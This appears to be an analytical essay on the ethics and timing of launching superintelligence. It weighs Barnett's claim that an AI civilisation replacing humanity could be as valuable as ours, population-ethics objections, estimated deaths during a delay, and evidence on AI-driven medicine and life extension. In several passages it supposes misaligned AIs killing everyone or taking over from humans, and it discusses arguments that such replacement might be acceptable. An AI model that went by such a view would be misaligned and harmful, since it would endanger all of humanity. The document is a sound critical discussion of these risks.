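Commenters mostly disputed the idea that a civilisation of AIs would be worth about as much as ours. One called this a very strong claim for which Barnett had given no evidence, and said that he couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling the alternative speciesism. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be far better than ours or far worse, and that he saw no reason to assume either by default.

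Uncertainty in both directions is not enough to support Barnett's conclusion. For a total utilitarian, the human and AI futures would have to be about equal in expected value, because with 10<sup>23</sup> lives at stake even a 1% difference outweighs anything that could happen to people alive now. If the AI future were 1% worse, nearly any delay that made it less likely would be worthwhile. A total utilitarian who thought it 1% better should hope that AIs replace us, which is further than Barnett goes. Another commenter argued that the AI future is worse in expectation because we know that human lives matter but don't know whether AI lives would. If there is a 30% chance that the AIs would feel nothing and have no interests, their civilisation loses 30% of its expected value, unless it would be better than ours in the other 70% of cases.

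Barnett accepts that one could argue for delay on these grounds, or on the grounds that misaligned AIs would create immense suffering. He objects that supporters of delay rarely make the argument or offer evidence for it, and that many effective altruists also think AIs will probably be conscious. He may be right about what people had written, but his conclusion then becomes a weaker claim about how others have argued.

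Other replies came from people who don't aim at impartial value. One commenter said that AIs will probably not care about the things we care about, so the universe would be worse "by our lights" if they controlled it. Barnett asked whom "our" referred to. He said that his own values differ from those of most humans, and that the values of people now alive will disappear anyway as the generations change. He invented the word "shumanity" for the set of all humans now living, to argue that a future of unborn humans is not *their* future either. He also suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to see whether they still sounded impartial.

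The best answer Barnett received was that being replaced by AIs differs in degree from being replaced by the next generation. Children share genes and a culture with their parents, so they will probably keep much of what their parents value, and the commenter saw no comparable reason to expect this from AIs. Barnett replied that the AIs would not be arbitrary minds either, because humans would train them and supply their training data. That is a fair point about AIs whose training went well, but it is less reassuring about AIs that had killed eight billion people. The comparison with generations also overlooks that parents usually choose to have their children and are rarely killed by them.

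Barnett's thought experiment has a similar problem. In one scenario, everyone gets another hundred years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would prefer the first scenario, and he is probably right. But that shows only that there is a limit to what people would sacrifice to preserve the species. Finding out how much they care would require a closer choice, such as a hundred good years followed by aliens or ninety-five good years followed by humans.

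Even someone who accepted all of this might want to delay for the AIs' sake. One commenter argued that some AI civilisations would surely be better than others, and that studying which traits make AIs cooperative and peaceful could improve whatever comes after us. Barnett replied that extra time doesn't guarantee better AIs, since people could use it to build in their own prejudices. He added that a pause would lead to deaths and that governments would need a great deal of coercion and surveillance to enforce one. But he conceded that a short pause of guaranteed length, devoted to improving the AIs and with no other downsides, might bring some benefit. The remaining disagreement about pauses is practical, and the impartial argument supports taking some care.

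### The objection from who exists

Barnett's argument does not affect the theories. He is impartial about future generations and partial to the living, whereas presentists give future generations no weight, which is what most population ethicists object to.

The most famous objection to leaving future people out is the non-identity problem. If nobody can be better off for having been created, and an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, then having a child with a wonderful life is no better than having a different child whose life is barely worth living, which many people find absurd.

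Thornley doubts that the objection still works as it used to. A growing number of philosophers accept the supposedly absurd conclusion, and others have built wide views that avoid it. So he offers a new argument against both groups. In his examples, a life at level 1 is barely good, one at level 10 is mediocre and one at level 100 is wonderful. You can choose between:

- **Amy alone**, at level 1;
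- **Bobby alone**, at level 100;
- **both of them**, at level 10 each.

On a narrow view, you would be free to choose either of the first two options if they were the only ones. Thornley asks what a narrow theorist should think once it is possible to create both, and he finds all three possible answers implausible.

Suppose you are still permitted to create Amy alone. Creating both children would have been better for Amy, given Bobby a good life, and left the two equally well off. It seems wrong to pick an option that is worse in so many ways. A defender might reply that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had a life at level 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, but no reason to create only Amy.

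Suppose instead that you may create both. Then you may cut Bobby's life from 100 to 10 to add one mediocre life worth 10. Even a total utilitarian would refuse, because the total falls from 100 to 20, although people often accuse utilitarians of making particular people worse off for the sake of larger numbers.

The remaining answer is that you must create only Bobby. But then adding an option that it would be wrong to choose has made it wrong to create Amy, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when offered apple or blueberry. When the waiter came back to say there was also cherry, Morgenbesser said that in that case he would have the blueberry.

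A presentist gives the first two of these answers. Neither Amy nor Bobby exists yet, so neither counts, and all three choices are equally good. The same reasoning makes a presentist indifferent to how well the people of 2150 are governed after a successful launch.

#### The trouble with wide views

On a wide view, you must create Bobby when the choice is between him and Amy, so Thornley uses a different case. You first make a final decision about whether to create Amy at level 1, then decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Person-affecting theorists leave each decision, taken separately, up to you. But if you create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, the result is the same as choosing Amy over Bobby, which is wrong on a wide view.

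Suppose the wide theorist permits the sequence. Thornley imagines that you carry out each decision by pulling a lever. If somebody ties the levers together, you face a single choice between Amy and Bobby, and pulling them becomes wrong. It is odd that tying the levers together should change whether pulling them is wrong.

If the wide theorist forbids the sequence, whether a friend should have a child depends, strangely, on her earlier decisions. She must have the child if she once had another with a worse life than this one would have, but she must not if she once declined to have a happier child, even if this one's life would be wonderful.

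Thornley considers compromises, such as judging the sequence by what you foresaw or intended when you created Amy. He shows that every wide theorist must let either the string or the past affect what is permissible. Letting the past matter is easier to accept, since people often let past choices bind them when they stick to a plan, and some decision theorists defend this as rational. But Thornley asks for whose sake you would now have to create Bobby. Amy already exists and gains nothing from it. If the reason is Bobby's sake, or nobody's, it would hold even if you had never created Amy, so you should create Bobby either way.

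The puzzle about levers seems less damaging than the trilemma, so someone drawn to person-affecting ideas has a good reason to move from a narrow view to a wide one. But wide views give the case for speed little support. In the Fast and Slow example, the wide views either favoured Slow once enough people came later or switched to favouring Slow when ten years of preparation made later lives very slightly better.

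Thornley also criticizes these views in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, using cases like Parfit's in which one person divides into two. He argues that person-affecting theorists must either face versions of the problems that trouble impersonal views or give up much of what made their views person-affecting.

The impersonal alternatives have problems too. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and in 1984 Parfit admitted he had found no theory that avoided it while also solving the non-identity problem and two related ones. Thornley concludes only that we are required to create people with good lives *when all else is equal*. In a choice about when to launch superintelligence, hundreds of millions of deaths count against waiting, and his argument doesn't tell us how to weigh them. He calls it only a plausible upshot that governments should do more to prevent extinction.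 Still, as the Fast and Slow example showed, even a very small weight on creating good lives could favour waiting if humanity's future were long.

### Is extinction worse than eight billion deaths?

Many people reject presentism for a simpler reason. They think that if a launch killed everyone, the end of humanity would be a loss beyond the deaths themselves. Habryka tests this by imagining that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. He is confident that nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe, although nobody dies early. A presentist can explain some of that reaction, since many people would be unhappy not to have children and the last generation would grow old with nobody to look after it. But Habryka stipulates that their lives are happy, and most people would probably still be horrified.

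He also thinks that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. As stated, this is unfair to presentists, since a slim chance of immortality is a bad bet even for the people making it. The objection is stronger if the chances were good. If each of ten past generations had accepted a 10% risk of extinction for a real prospect of very long life, humanity would have had about a 35% chance of surviving them all. On a presentist view, each generation would have been right to take the risk, and the billions of people who never lived as a result would not have counted.

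Habryka makes a similar point about delay. He argues that if people would slow AI down only when each year of delay removed more than one percentage point of extinction risk, then applying that standard consistently would mean accepting at least a 1% chance of death each year in exchange for speed. Over a century, a 1% annual risk compounds to a 63% chance of extinction. Another commenter objected that the gambling would stop once AI had cured ageing, because someone who wanted today's people to live a thousand years would then have no reason to take further risks. This seems right about AI, where the trade is made more or less once, but it doesn't justify the general principle, since another technology might offer a later generation a similar trade.

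### What existing people care about

Counting only people who now exist doesn't settle what is good for them. Bostrom's models measure this in quality-adjusted years of life, but living people also care about other people and about what happens after their own deaths. The argument for speed usually assumes both that only existing people count and that only their own health and longevity count, and someone could accept the first assumption without the second.

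Bostrom considers people's concern for one another. An old person who would personally gain from an early launch might accept some delay for the sake of a grandchild with many years left, but younger people might also accept more haste for the sake of parents and grandparents they love. He thinks these effects "might total up to roughly a wash". He adds that if we give extra weight to the worse off, and the old are worse off because they have less time left, their love for younger people would count for more and favour slightly later dates.

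This reasoning is sensible for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't extend to people's hopes for later generations, because no opposing concern offsets those hopes. Your wish to save your mother can favor faster AI while your wish to protect your daughter favors caution. But if you also want your daughter to have grandchildren, or humanity to go on, you have no equal concern for the distant past that favors speed.

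Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about possible future generations. When Kulveit raised the point on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that a wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had put off. This is questionable, because people alive now hold that wish, and satisfying it may be good for them on theories of well-being that include getting what you want from life. Another LessWrong commenter suggested this in defence of person-affecting views. If Habryka cares strongly about humanity's long-run survival, a view that respects the life goals of existing people should give that survival some weight for his sake.

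The commenter also defended person-affecting views against a harsher remark by Habryka, who had compared Bostrom's perspective to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. The comparison is wrong because Bostrom's perspective gives every living person equal weight, including billions of strangers. It better fits a version of the perspective that ignores what those strangers want for their descendants.

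One participant thought that including such wishes would change little, because most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and have been having fewer children. Habryka said that governments routinely plan beyond their citizens' lifetimes. Bostrom answered that they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population, and that they run up debts for later generations to pay. He thought governments acted more as if they were trying to benefit existing citizens than all possible people equally. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive stays happy.

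A small amount of this concern can decide the choice when the options are close. In the earlier example, Fast led to about 130 million fewer expected deaths among people now alive, and Slow made humanity's survival six percentage points more likely. Even counting only the interests of people alive today, Slow becomes better if the average person values humanity's continuing after them at more than about 27% of the value of their own life. Someone who values it that much would accept a 27% chance of dying now to make sure that humanity outlived them. Many people would refuse that gamble, though some parents might take it.

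## How many people would die during a delay?

The Fast and Slow example assumed that about 650 million people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. Multiplying today's annual deaths by ten isn't enough to check that figure, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died even without it, and some of the others haven't been born yet.

### Deaths a year and their causes

The often repeated figure of 170,000 deaths a day is accurate. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, which reproduces UN data, gives 62.39 million deaths for 2024, or 170,463 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023, since updated) puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million, in a world population of about 8.2 billion. Other estimates are slightly lower. According to a WHO news release, *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026), about 61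 million people died in 2023. The academic Global Burden of Disease study estimated 60.1 million deaths for the same year, or about 165,000 a day, as reported in Down To Earth's *Non communicable diseases surge*.

All these totals are partly modelled, because many countries keep poor records. The UN estimates in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) end in 2023, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 are projections. The next update is due in July 2027. Causes of death are less certain than totals, because countries reported a cause for only about a third of the deaths in 2023, according to WHO.

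The claim that two thirds of deaths are due to ageing is harder to check, because doctors usually record heart disease or cancer as the cause, not old age. The nearest official category is noncommunicable disease, which includes heart disease, stroke, cancer, diabetes and dementia. WHO's estimates, summarised in *Public health round-up*, attribute 74% of deaths in 2023 to these diseases, up from 58% in 2000. Press reports on the Global Burden of Disease study say nearly two thirds, but Down To Earth applies that share to "mortality and morbidity" together, so the figure seems to include illness as well as deaths.

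Not every death from a noncommunicable disease is due to ageing, since some of these diseases kill children. The UN's *Ensure healthy lives and promote well-being for all at all ages* reports that noncommunicable diseases killed 18 million people under 70 in 2021. Subtracting those from all noncommunicable disease deaths, which are 74% of WHO's total of 61 million deaths, leaves about 27 million, or 44% of all deaths. Counting only these is too strict, because a heart attack at 65 usually has a lot to do with age. It also leaves out old people who die of pneumonia or a fall that they would have survived at thirty. Two thirds of all deaths is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it depends on which deaths you count as due to ageing.

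The other 26% of deaths come from infections, complications of pregnancy and birth, and injuries. Injuries alone account for somewhat less than a tenth of all deaths. The harm from a delay depends less on how many deaths are due to ageing than on how many AI would have prevented.

### From annual deaths to the cost of a delay

The number of deaths that a delay causes is roughly:

**deaths caused = T × D × s × p**

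Here T is the length of the delay in years, D is the number of people who would die each year around the time the cures would have come, s is the share of those deaths that AI would prevent, and p is the probability that the launch is safe.

The formula includes the probability because a delay causes no extra deaths if the launch would have killed everyone anyway. In that case, the people who die during the delay lose nothing by waiting, and everyone else gains some time. The formula covers only the deaths caused by waiting. Any reduction in risk from the delay is a separate benefit to weigh against those deaths.

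#### Which years matter

No decision about AI can prevent today's deaths, which people who argue for speed often cite. Suppose that without a delay, superintelligence would arrive in 2035 and its cures in 2040. If a policy postpones both by a year, the people who die in 2030 will die either way. The delay harms people who would have been saved in 2040 but now have to wait until 2041.

Using today's figure understates the deaths because the annual number is rising. Statistics Times' *World population* projects that the population will be growing by only 41 million a year in 2050, while births stay between 130 and 140 million a year over the coming decades. That implies 90 to 100 million deaths a year by 2050. Deaths are rising because the population is aging, even though the age-adjusted global death rate has fallen by about two thirds since 1950, according to *Global age-sex-specific all-cause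 mortality and life expectancy estimates*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study.

If annual deaths rise steadily from 63 million in 2025 to 95 million in 2050, about 700 million people would die during a ten-year delay to cures that would otherwise arrive now. If the cures would otherwise arrive in 2040, about 880 million would die during a delay of the same length. Both numbers could be lower if ordinary medicine improved faster than the UN expects.

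#### Why a slow roll-out does not change the cost

Cures would reach people gradually after launch. A year's delay would hold back every stage of the roll-out, so it would harm more people than the few who would have benefited in the first year.

Suppose 62 million people die each year, and the cures reach another 5% of the world every year for twenty years, preventing all deaths among the people they reach. If the roll-out starts a year late, coverage is five percentage points lower in each of those twenty years than it would have been, so an extra 3.1 million people die each year. That adds up to 62 million deaths, the same number a one-year delay would cause if the cures reached everybody at once.

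This holds only if the delay moves the whole roll-out back by the same amount. If governments used the extra year to build clinics or prepare clinical trials, the cures might spread faster, and fewer people would die. If researchers lost funding or moved to other work during the pause, more people would die. A slow roll-out also means that the deaths caused by the delay come in later years, when annual deaths are higher.

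#### People not yet born

Some of the people who would die during a delay do not exist yet, so a presentist leaves them out. Most of them would be small children. According to Down To Earth, the Global Burden of Disease study counted 4.67 million deaths under the age of five in 2023. In a ten-year delay starting now, nearly all the children who died in the later years would have been born after it began. At the 2023 rate, about 45 million children born during the delay would die before it ended. Subtracting them from 700 million deaths leaves roughly 655 million among people now alive, close to the 650 million assumed earlier and to Barnett's 8.3% of the present population.

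If the cures came decades from now, presentists would also leave out teenagers and young adults born in the meantime, but few people die at those ages. The UN projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or older, up from 17% in 1995. Everyone who will be 80 or older then is already alive, so presentists would still count most of the people a late cure would save.

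#### One month, one year and ten years

The share of deaths that AI would prevent is the most uncertain number in the formula. For a high value, we can use Bostrom's assumption that successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's mortality to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.05% to 0.08% a year. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would mean 4 to 7 million deaths a year instead of 62 million, a reduction of about 90%. Most deaths among people in their early twenties come from accidents, violence and suicide, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could reduce those too.

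For a low value, suppose AI prevents a quarter of deaths. This could happen if it cured some major diseases but did little about ageing, or if poor countries never got most of the treatments. Whether either share is realistic is a medical question. The figures below assume a 90% chance of a safe launch, as in Fast.

| Length of delay | All deaths in that time | Deaths caused if AI would prevent 90% | Deaths caused if AI would prevent 25% |
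|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5.2 million | 4.2 million | 1.2 million |
| One year | 62 million | 50 million | 14 million |
| Ten years | 700 million | 570 million | 160 million |

The ten-year row reflects the rising number of deaths and includes children not yet born. WHO links the COVID-19 pandemic to about 22 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023. A year's delay would lead to more than twice as many deaths as the pandemic on the high share, and about two thirds as many on the low share. Even the low share gives a very large number, so someone who wants a pause needs to show that it would do a lot of good.

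### How much safer must a year's delay make the launch?

Suppose first that AI would prevent every death and that the launch will probably go well. During a one-year delay, 62 million people would then die whom AI could have saved, while lowering the extinction risk by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points (one chance in 132). For a one-month delay, the threshold is only about 0.06 points.

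This reduction is a little lower than the threshold of one percentage point a year from the arguments between Barnett, Habryka and their commenters. It is also measured in percentage points, whereas the rate of safety progress is a fraction of the remaining risk. If the risk is 50%, a year's delay breaks even when it removes less than 1% of that risk, partly because the people who die waiting had only an even chance of being saved. At a risk of 10% it has to remove about 7% of the risk, and at 2% more than a third. The same amount of safety work can therefore justify a delay when AI is very dangerous but not when it is already fairly safe.

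In the Fast and Slow example, safety work removed about 9% of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting would cut the risk from 10% to about 9.1%, which is enough to justify the delay, but the tenth would cut it only from 4.4% to 4%, which is not enough. So Slow could be worse than Fast even though a shorter delay would be better than both.

If the initial risk is low, a long delay can't save more of the people alive today than would die during it. About 8% of them would die in ten years of waiting. If AI would prevent all of those deaths and the risk of launching now were below 8%, someone who counted only the lives of people alive today would reject a ten-year delay even if it made the launch perfectly safe. If AI would prevent only a quarter of those deaths, the same would be true only at risks below about 2%.

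The table below gives the break-even point for a one-year delay under different assumptions. Except where noted, the assumptions are that AI would prevent every death, the launch risk is small, and 62 million people die a year.

| Assumption | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| Counting lives | 0.76 points |
| AI would prevent 90% of deaths, with a 10% launch risk | 0.61 points |
| AI would prevent 25% of deaths, with a 10% launch risk | 0.17 points |
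| Counting ordinary years of life | 0.42 points |
| Counting years of life, with 1,400 years after a safe launch | 0.69 points |
| Counting lives, with cures that would have come in 2050 | just under 1 point |

The share of deaths that AI would prevent has the largest effect. If AI would prevent a quarter of deaths instead of all of them, a delay needs to add only a quarter as much safety to be worthwhile, because three quarters of the people who die during it would have died anyway. The 2050 figure is higher because a larger part of the population will be old by then. Counting only people alive today, it would be higher still, perhaps 1.3 points, because the youngest of them will be in their mid-twenties and a larger share will die each year.

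#### Counting years instead of lives

A count of lives treats the death of a 90-year-old during a delay as equal to the death of a five-year-old in a failed launch. Many people would rather count the years each person loses. WHO estimated that an average of 22 years of life were lost for each excess death in the first two years of the pandemic, according to UN News' *Chronic diseases taking ‘immense and increasing toll on lives’, warns WHO* (2023). Extinction would take 40 years from the average living person, by Bostrom's estimate. If each death during a delay also took 22 years, a death in a failed launch would count almost twice as much as a death during a delay, and the break-even point would drop from 0.76 to about 0.42 points. It would drop further if we counted the extra years that cures would have given the people killed by a failed launch.

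Pandemic deaths are only a rough guide to deaths in general. The Tribune's *Non-communicable diseases drive two-thirds of global deaths* reports, citing the Global Burden of Disease study, that the average age at death rose from 46.4 in 1990 to 62.9 in 2023. As that average rises, each person who dies during a delay will lose fewer years of ordinary life, although more people will die.

Most of this adjustment disappears if people live very long lives after a launch. If superintelligence could restore a 90-year-old to youth and give her another 1,400 years, she would lose as much by dying a month before the launch as a child would. Everyone would then lose about the same amount by dying, so the break-even point would return to nearly 0.76 points. It would stay slightly lower because people get an ordinary year of life while they wait, which is worth about 0.07 points.

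Counting years of life rather than lives makes a delay look worse only if the people who die during it would have gained more years than the average person. That is unlikely, because most of them are old.

#### A problem with Bostrom's death rate

Bostrom's timing models use a much higher death rate than the real one. He assumes that before AGI everyone faces the same constant risk of dying each year. For people to live another 40 years on average, that risk must be 2.5%, which would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. The real rate is 0.76%, or 62 million deaths a year. This is also compatible with an average of 40 more years, because most people are young, and their risk of dying is low now and rises later.

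The simplification doesn't matter when the choice is between launching now and never launching, since that depends only on total life expectancy. But it makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly. At a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about 22% of the people now alive would die within ten years, compared with about 8% based on UN figures. The break-even point for a year's delay would be about 2.5 percentage points instead of 0.76. Over several decades the error shrinks, because the people now alive will grow old and their real death rate will rise above 2.5%. But Bostrom mostly recommends delays of a few months or years, and for those his model exaggerates the loss of life.

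## Would advanced AI save people now alive?

The number of deaths a delay causes depends on how many AI would have prevented, and the estimates above range from a quarter of deaths to nine tenths. Häggström finds Bostrom's accelerationism abhorrent but accepts something like the higher figure, writing that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" if somebody builds an aligned superintelligence. Whether he is right depends on how fast such a system could turn ideas into treatments and how much any treatment can do about ageing.

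### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known optimistic account is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for weeks, and runs as millions of copies thinking 10 to 100 times faster than people. It would analyse data, and it would also design and direct experiments by controlling lab robots or telling human staff what to do.

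Amodei thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things precisely, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few people often make these discoveries, and often could have made them years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that biology is held back more by a lack of talent than by a lack of experiments, and that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold, giving us the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that we could get a century's progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and cells and animals take time to grow.

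CRISPR's history also gives reason for less optimism. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could aim it at chosen DNA sequences, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. Much of the intervening time went to making it safe and testing it in patients, and greater intelligence would have shortened only part of that work. Amodei chose his examples with hindsight. Many neglected ideas turn out not to matter, and even a superintelligence would have to run some experiments to find the ones that do.

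He expects the compressed century to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, though he notes that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths. That caveat weakens the comparison more than he allows. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) attributes almost half of the Swiss gains for people born between 1900 and 1938 to fewer deaths under the age of five, and only about a fifth to fewer deaths over 60. Saving children can't raise life expectancy beyond the age at which old people die, so the 20th-century rise is poor evidence for another doubling.

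Amodei stated the reasoning more cautiously at Davos in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. If you believe that scientists would double the human lifespan in 100 years, he said, AI might do it in five to ten. But sceptics dispute whether scientists could do it in 100 years.

Some of the benefits he lists would also fail to reach people now alive. Embryo screening would prevent genetic disease in people not yet conceived. He expects AI to prevent Alzheimer's disease but thinks the damage in people who already have it may be very difficult to reverse.

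### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom assumes much longer lives than Amodei predicts. If everyone's yearly risk of dying stayed at about 0.07%, that of a healthy person in their early twenties, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. About half of people would die within the first thousand years, and a few would live for many thousands. Bostrom assumes people would have 40 years left without AI, which is global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded.

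Bostrom calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, since even young people's risks might fall further, but the estimate is conservative only if medicine can undo ageing. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, so treatment would have to cut her risk about seventyfold. Curing one disease at a time wouldn't achieve this, because an 85-year-old who survives cancer is still likely to die soon of heart failure, dementia or pneumonia. The 80-year-old would need something close to the body she had at 20. Bostrom supports the claim that superintelligence could provide this by citing two older books and Amodei's essay, which predicts lifespans of 150 years.

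People who expect lifespans of more than 150 years usually appeal to *escape velocity*, the subject of a 2004 article of that name by the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. If medicine adds more than a year to your remaining life expectancy every year, that expectancy keeps growing, so the first treatments need only keep you alive until better ones arrive. Amodei thinks this might happen once people live to 150, though he adds that "there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible." Past gains were far slower. Even demographers who expected the 20th century's gains to continue were extrapolating a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years a year.

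### From a discovery to a prevented death

Suppose an AI has an idea for treating a disease. Scientists need a *target*, usually a protein whose behaviour they want to change, and a molecule that changes it. They then test the molecule in cells and animals, and all this normally takes several years. Only after that can they give it to people. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, followed drugs through human trials between 2011 and 2020 and reported these averages:

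| Stage | Purpose | Average time | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in dozens of people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Signs of benefit, often in a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Proof of benefit, in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Approval | Regulators review the evidence | 1.3 years | 91% |

A drug that enters phase I therefore has about an 8% chance of approval, and the whole process takes ten and a half years.

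Advanced AI would help a great deal before trials begin, and also in phase II. Most drugs that reach phase II fail there, often because the drug's target matters less to the disease in patients than it did in mice. If a better understanding of biology doubled the phase II success rate, it would double a drug's overall chance of approval. But trials would still have to run long enough to show a drug's effects in patients, such as whether it stops a slow-growing tumour from coming back.

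Amodei replies that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and sample-size calculations support him. Suppose 10% of patients with some disease die each year, and a drug cuts this to 9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 27,000 patients. If the drug cut deaths to 2%, they would need about 270. He points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he estimates that a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts along the way. But the vaccine trials were also quick because many people were catching the virus, an advantage that trials for a disease that develops over decades would not have. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) replies that human imperfections and existing institutions and laws will hold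 AI back more than he expects.

After a drug is approved, somebody has to make it and get it to patients. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but large-scale treatment in Africa started only around 2003. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* puts women's life expectancy in 2023 at 83.7 years in high-income countries and 66.1 in sub-Saharan Africa. Much of that gap exists because treatments and services that rich countries already have don't reach everybody. Amodei hopes about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, since some inventions, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, are much easier to distribute. He says this would take a huge effort.

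In Bostrom's models, by contrast, death rates drop on the day of the launch. If the cures took twenty years to reach people, about 1.4 billion of those now alive, or 17%, would die before getting them, at the rising death rates used earlier. This delay hardly affects his comparison between launching now and never launching. Average life expectancy after a launch would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,170, and the highest acceptable risk would stay above 96%. But the delay matters a great deal to an 85-year-old, who would probably die before the cures arrived.

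### Testing a treatment for ageing

Treatments for ageing are especially hard to test. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), the biologist William Mair explains that worms, flies and mice live longer when fed 20% to 30% fewer calories. Testing this in humans would take a lifespan study with hundreds of people, which he says "we can't do". The best-known proposal for a human trial, Targeting Aging with Metformin, would avoid the need for a lifespan study by giving a diabetes drug to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and counting how many develop any of several diseases of old age.

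A faster way would be to use a *biomarker*, something researchers can measure now that predicts how a person will age. Amodei thinks that a reliable biomarker might be the most important thing the field needs. It would have to be something a drug can't improve without also improving people's health. Researchers can already estimate a person's biological age, but they would have to wait and see how long people live to be sure that lowering the estimate makes them live longer. Records from old trials and stored blood samples would help, and a superintelligence could no doubt make better use of them than we do.

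The treatment that Bostrom's assumption requires would be among the easiest to test. If it cut an 80-year-old's annual risk of death from 5% to 0.07%, a one-year trial with about 160 people in each group would probably detect the effect. Proving that a treatment slightly slowed ageing in healthy 40-year-olds would take far longer. So if AI produced true rejuvenation, we might know within a few years that it worked in old people. We still wouldn't know whether it caused cancer fifteen years later, or whether the risk of death would stay low for centuries. Many 80-year-olds would reasonably take it anyway, but a healthy 25-year-old would have good reason to wait.

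### What AI has done for medicine so far

The drug company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for a drug called rentosertib and to design the molecule. In 2025, its researchers and their colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on a phase II trial of 71 people in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 less. This is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug. Human testing had taken about three years by the end of this trial, and phase III was still to come.

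Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I had succeeded, as had 4 of the 10 that had completed phase II. If both rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, a drug entering trials would have about an 18% chance of approval, up from about 8%. But ten drugs are too few to distinguish 40% from the usual phase II success rate of 29%. In 2025, Recursion, a company built around AI, dropped one of its most advanced drugs, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

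Research on rejuvenation is at an earlier stage. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, a 2025 essay in favour of extending lifespan, describes how silencing a single gene nearly doubled the lifespan of worms. It also describes *cellular reprogramming*, which uses a few genes to return adult cells to a more youthful state and has prolonged the lives of aged animals. In 2025, OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences announced that a specialised AI model had redesigned two of the proteins involved, and that the new versions increased markers of reprogramming more than fiftyfold. The companies were reporting their own results, from cells in a dish. In January 2026, Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared it to try partial reprogramming in people with diseases of the optic nerve.

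A safety trial in one part of the body is far from making an 80-year-old young. If researchers reprogram cells too little, nothing happens, and if they go too far, the cells lose their identity and can form tumours. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 paper whose authors include a cancer cell biologist, gives reasons to doubt that any current proposal would let people live as long as they like, partly because the body's complexity would make it very hard to stop ageing without serious side effects. Mair is more hopeful, but says the field is in its infancy and nobody can know whether it will succeed.

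We can learn little about superintelligence from these results, because today's AI systems are only tools that human scientists use for parts of the work. But drug design was the first stage to speed up, and it was already one of the quicker ones.

### The evidence against radical life extension

The demographer Jay Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow early in this century. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century", covered the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, the paper found that improvements had slowed markedly since 1990. In these places, 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men born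 recently are expected to reach 100.

Olshansky and his colleagues also calculated that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require death rates from all causes to fall by 20.3%, and that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

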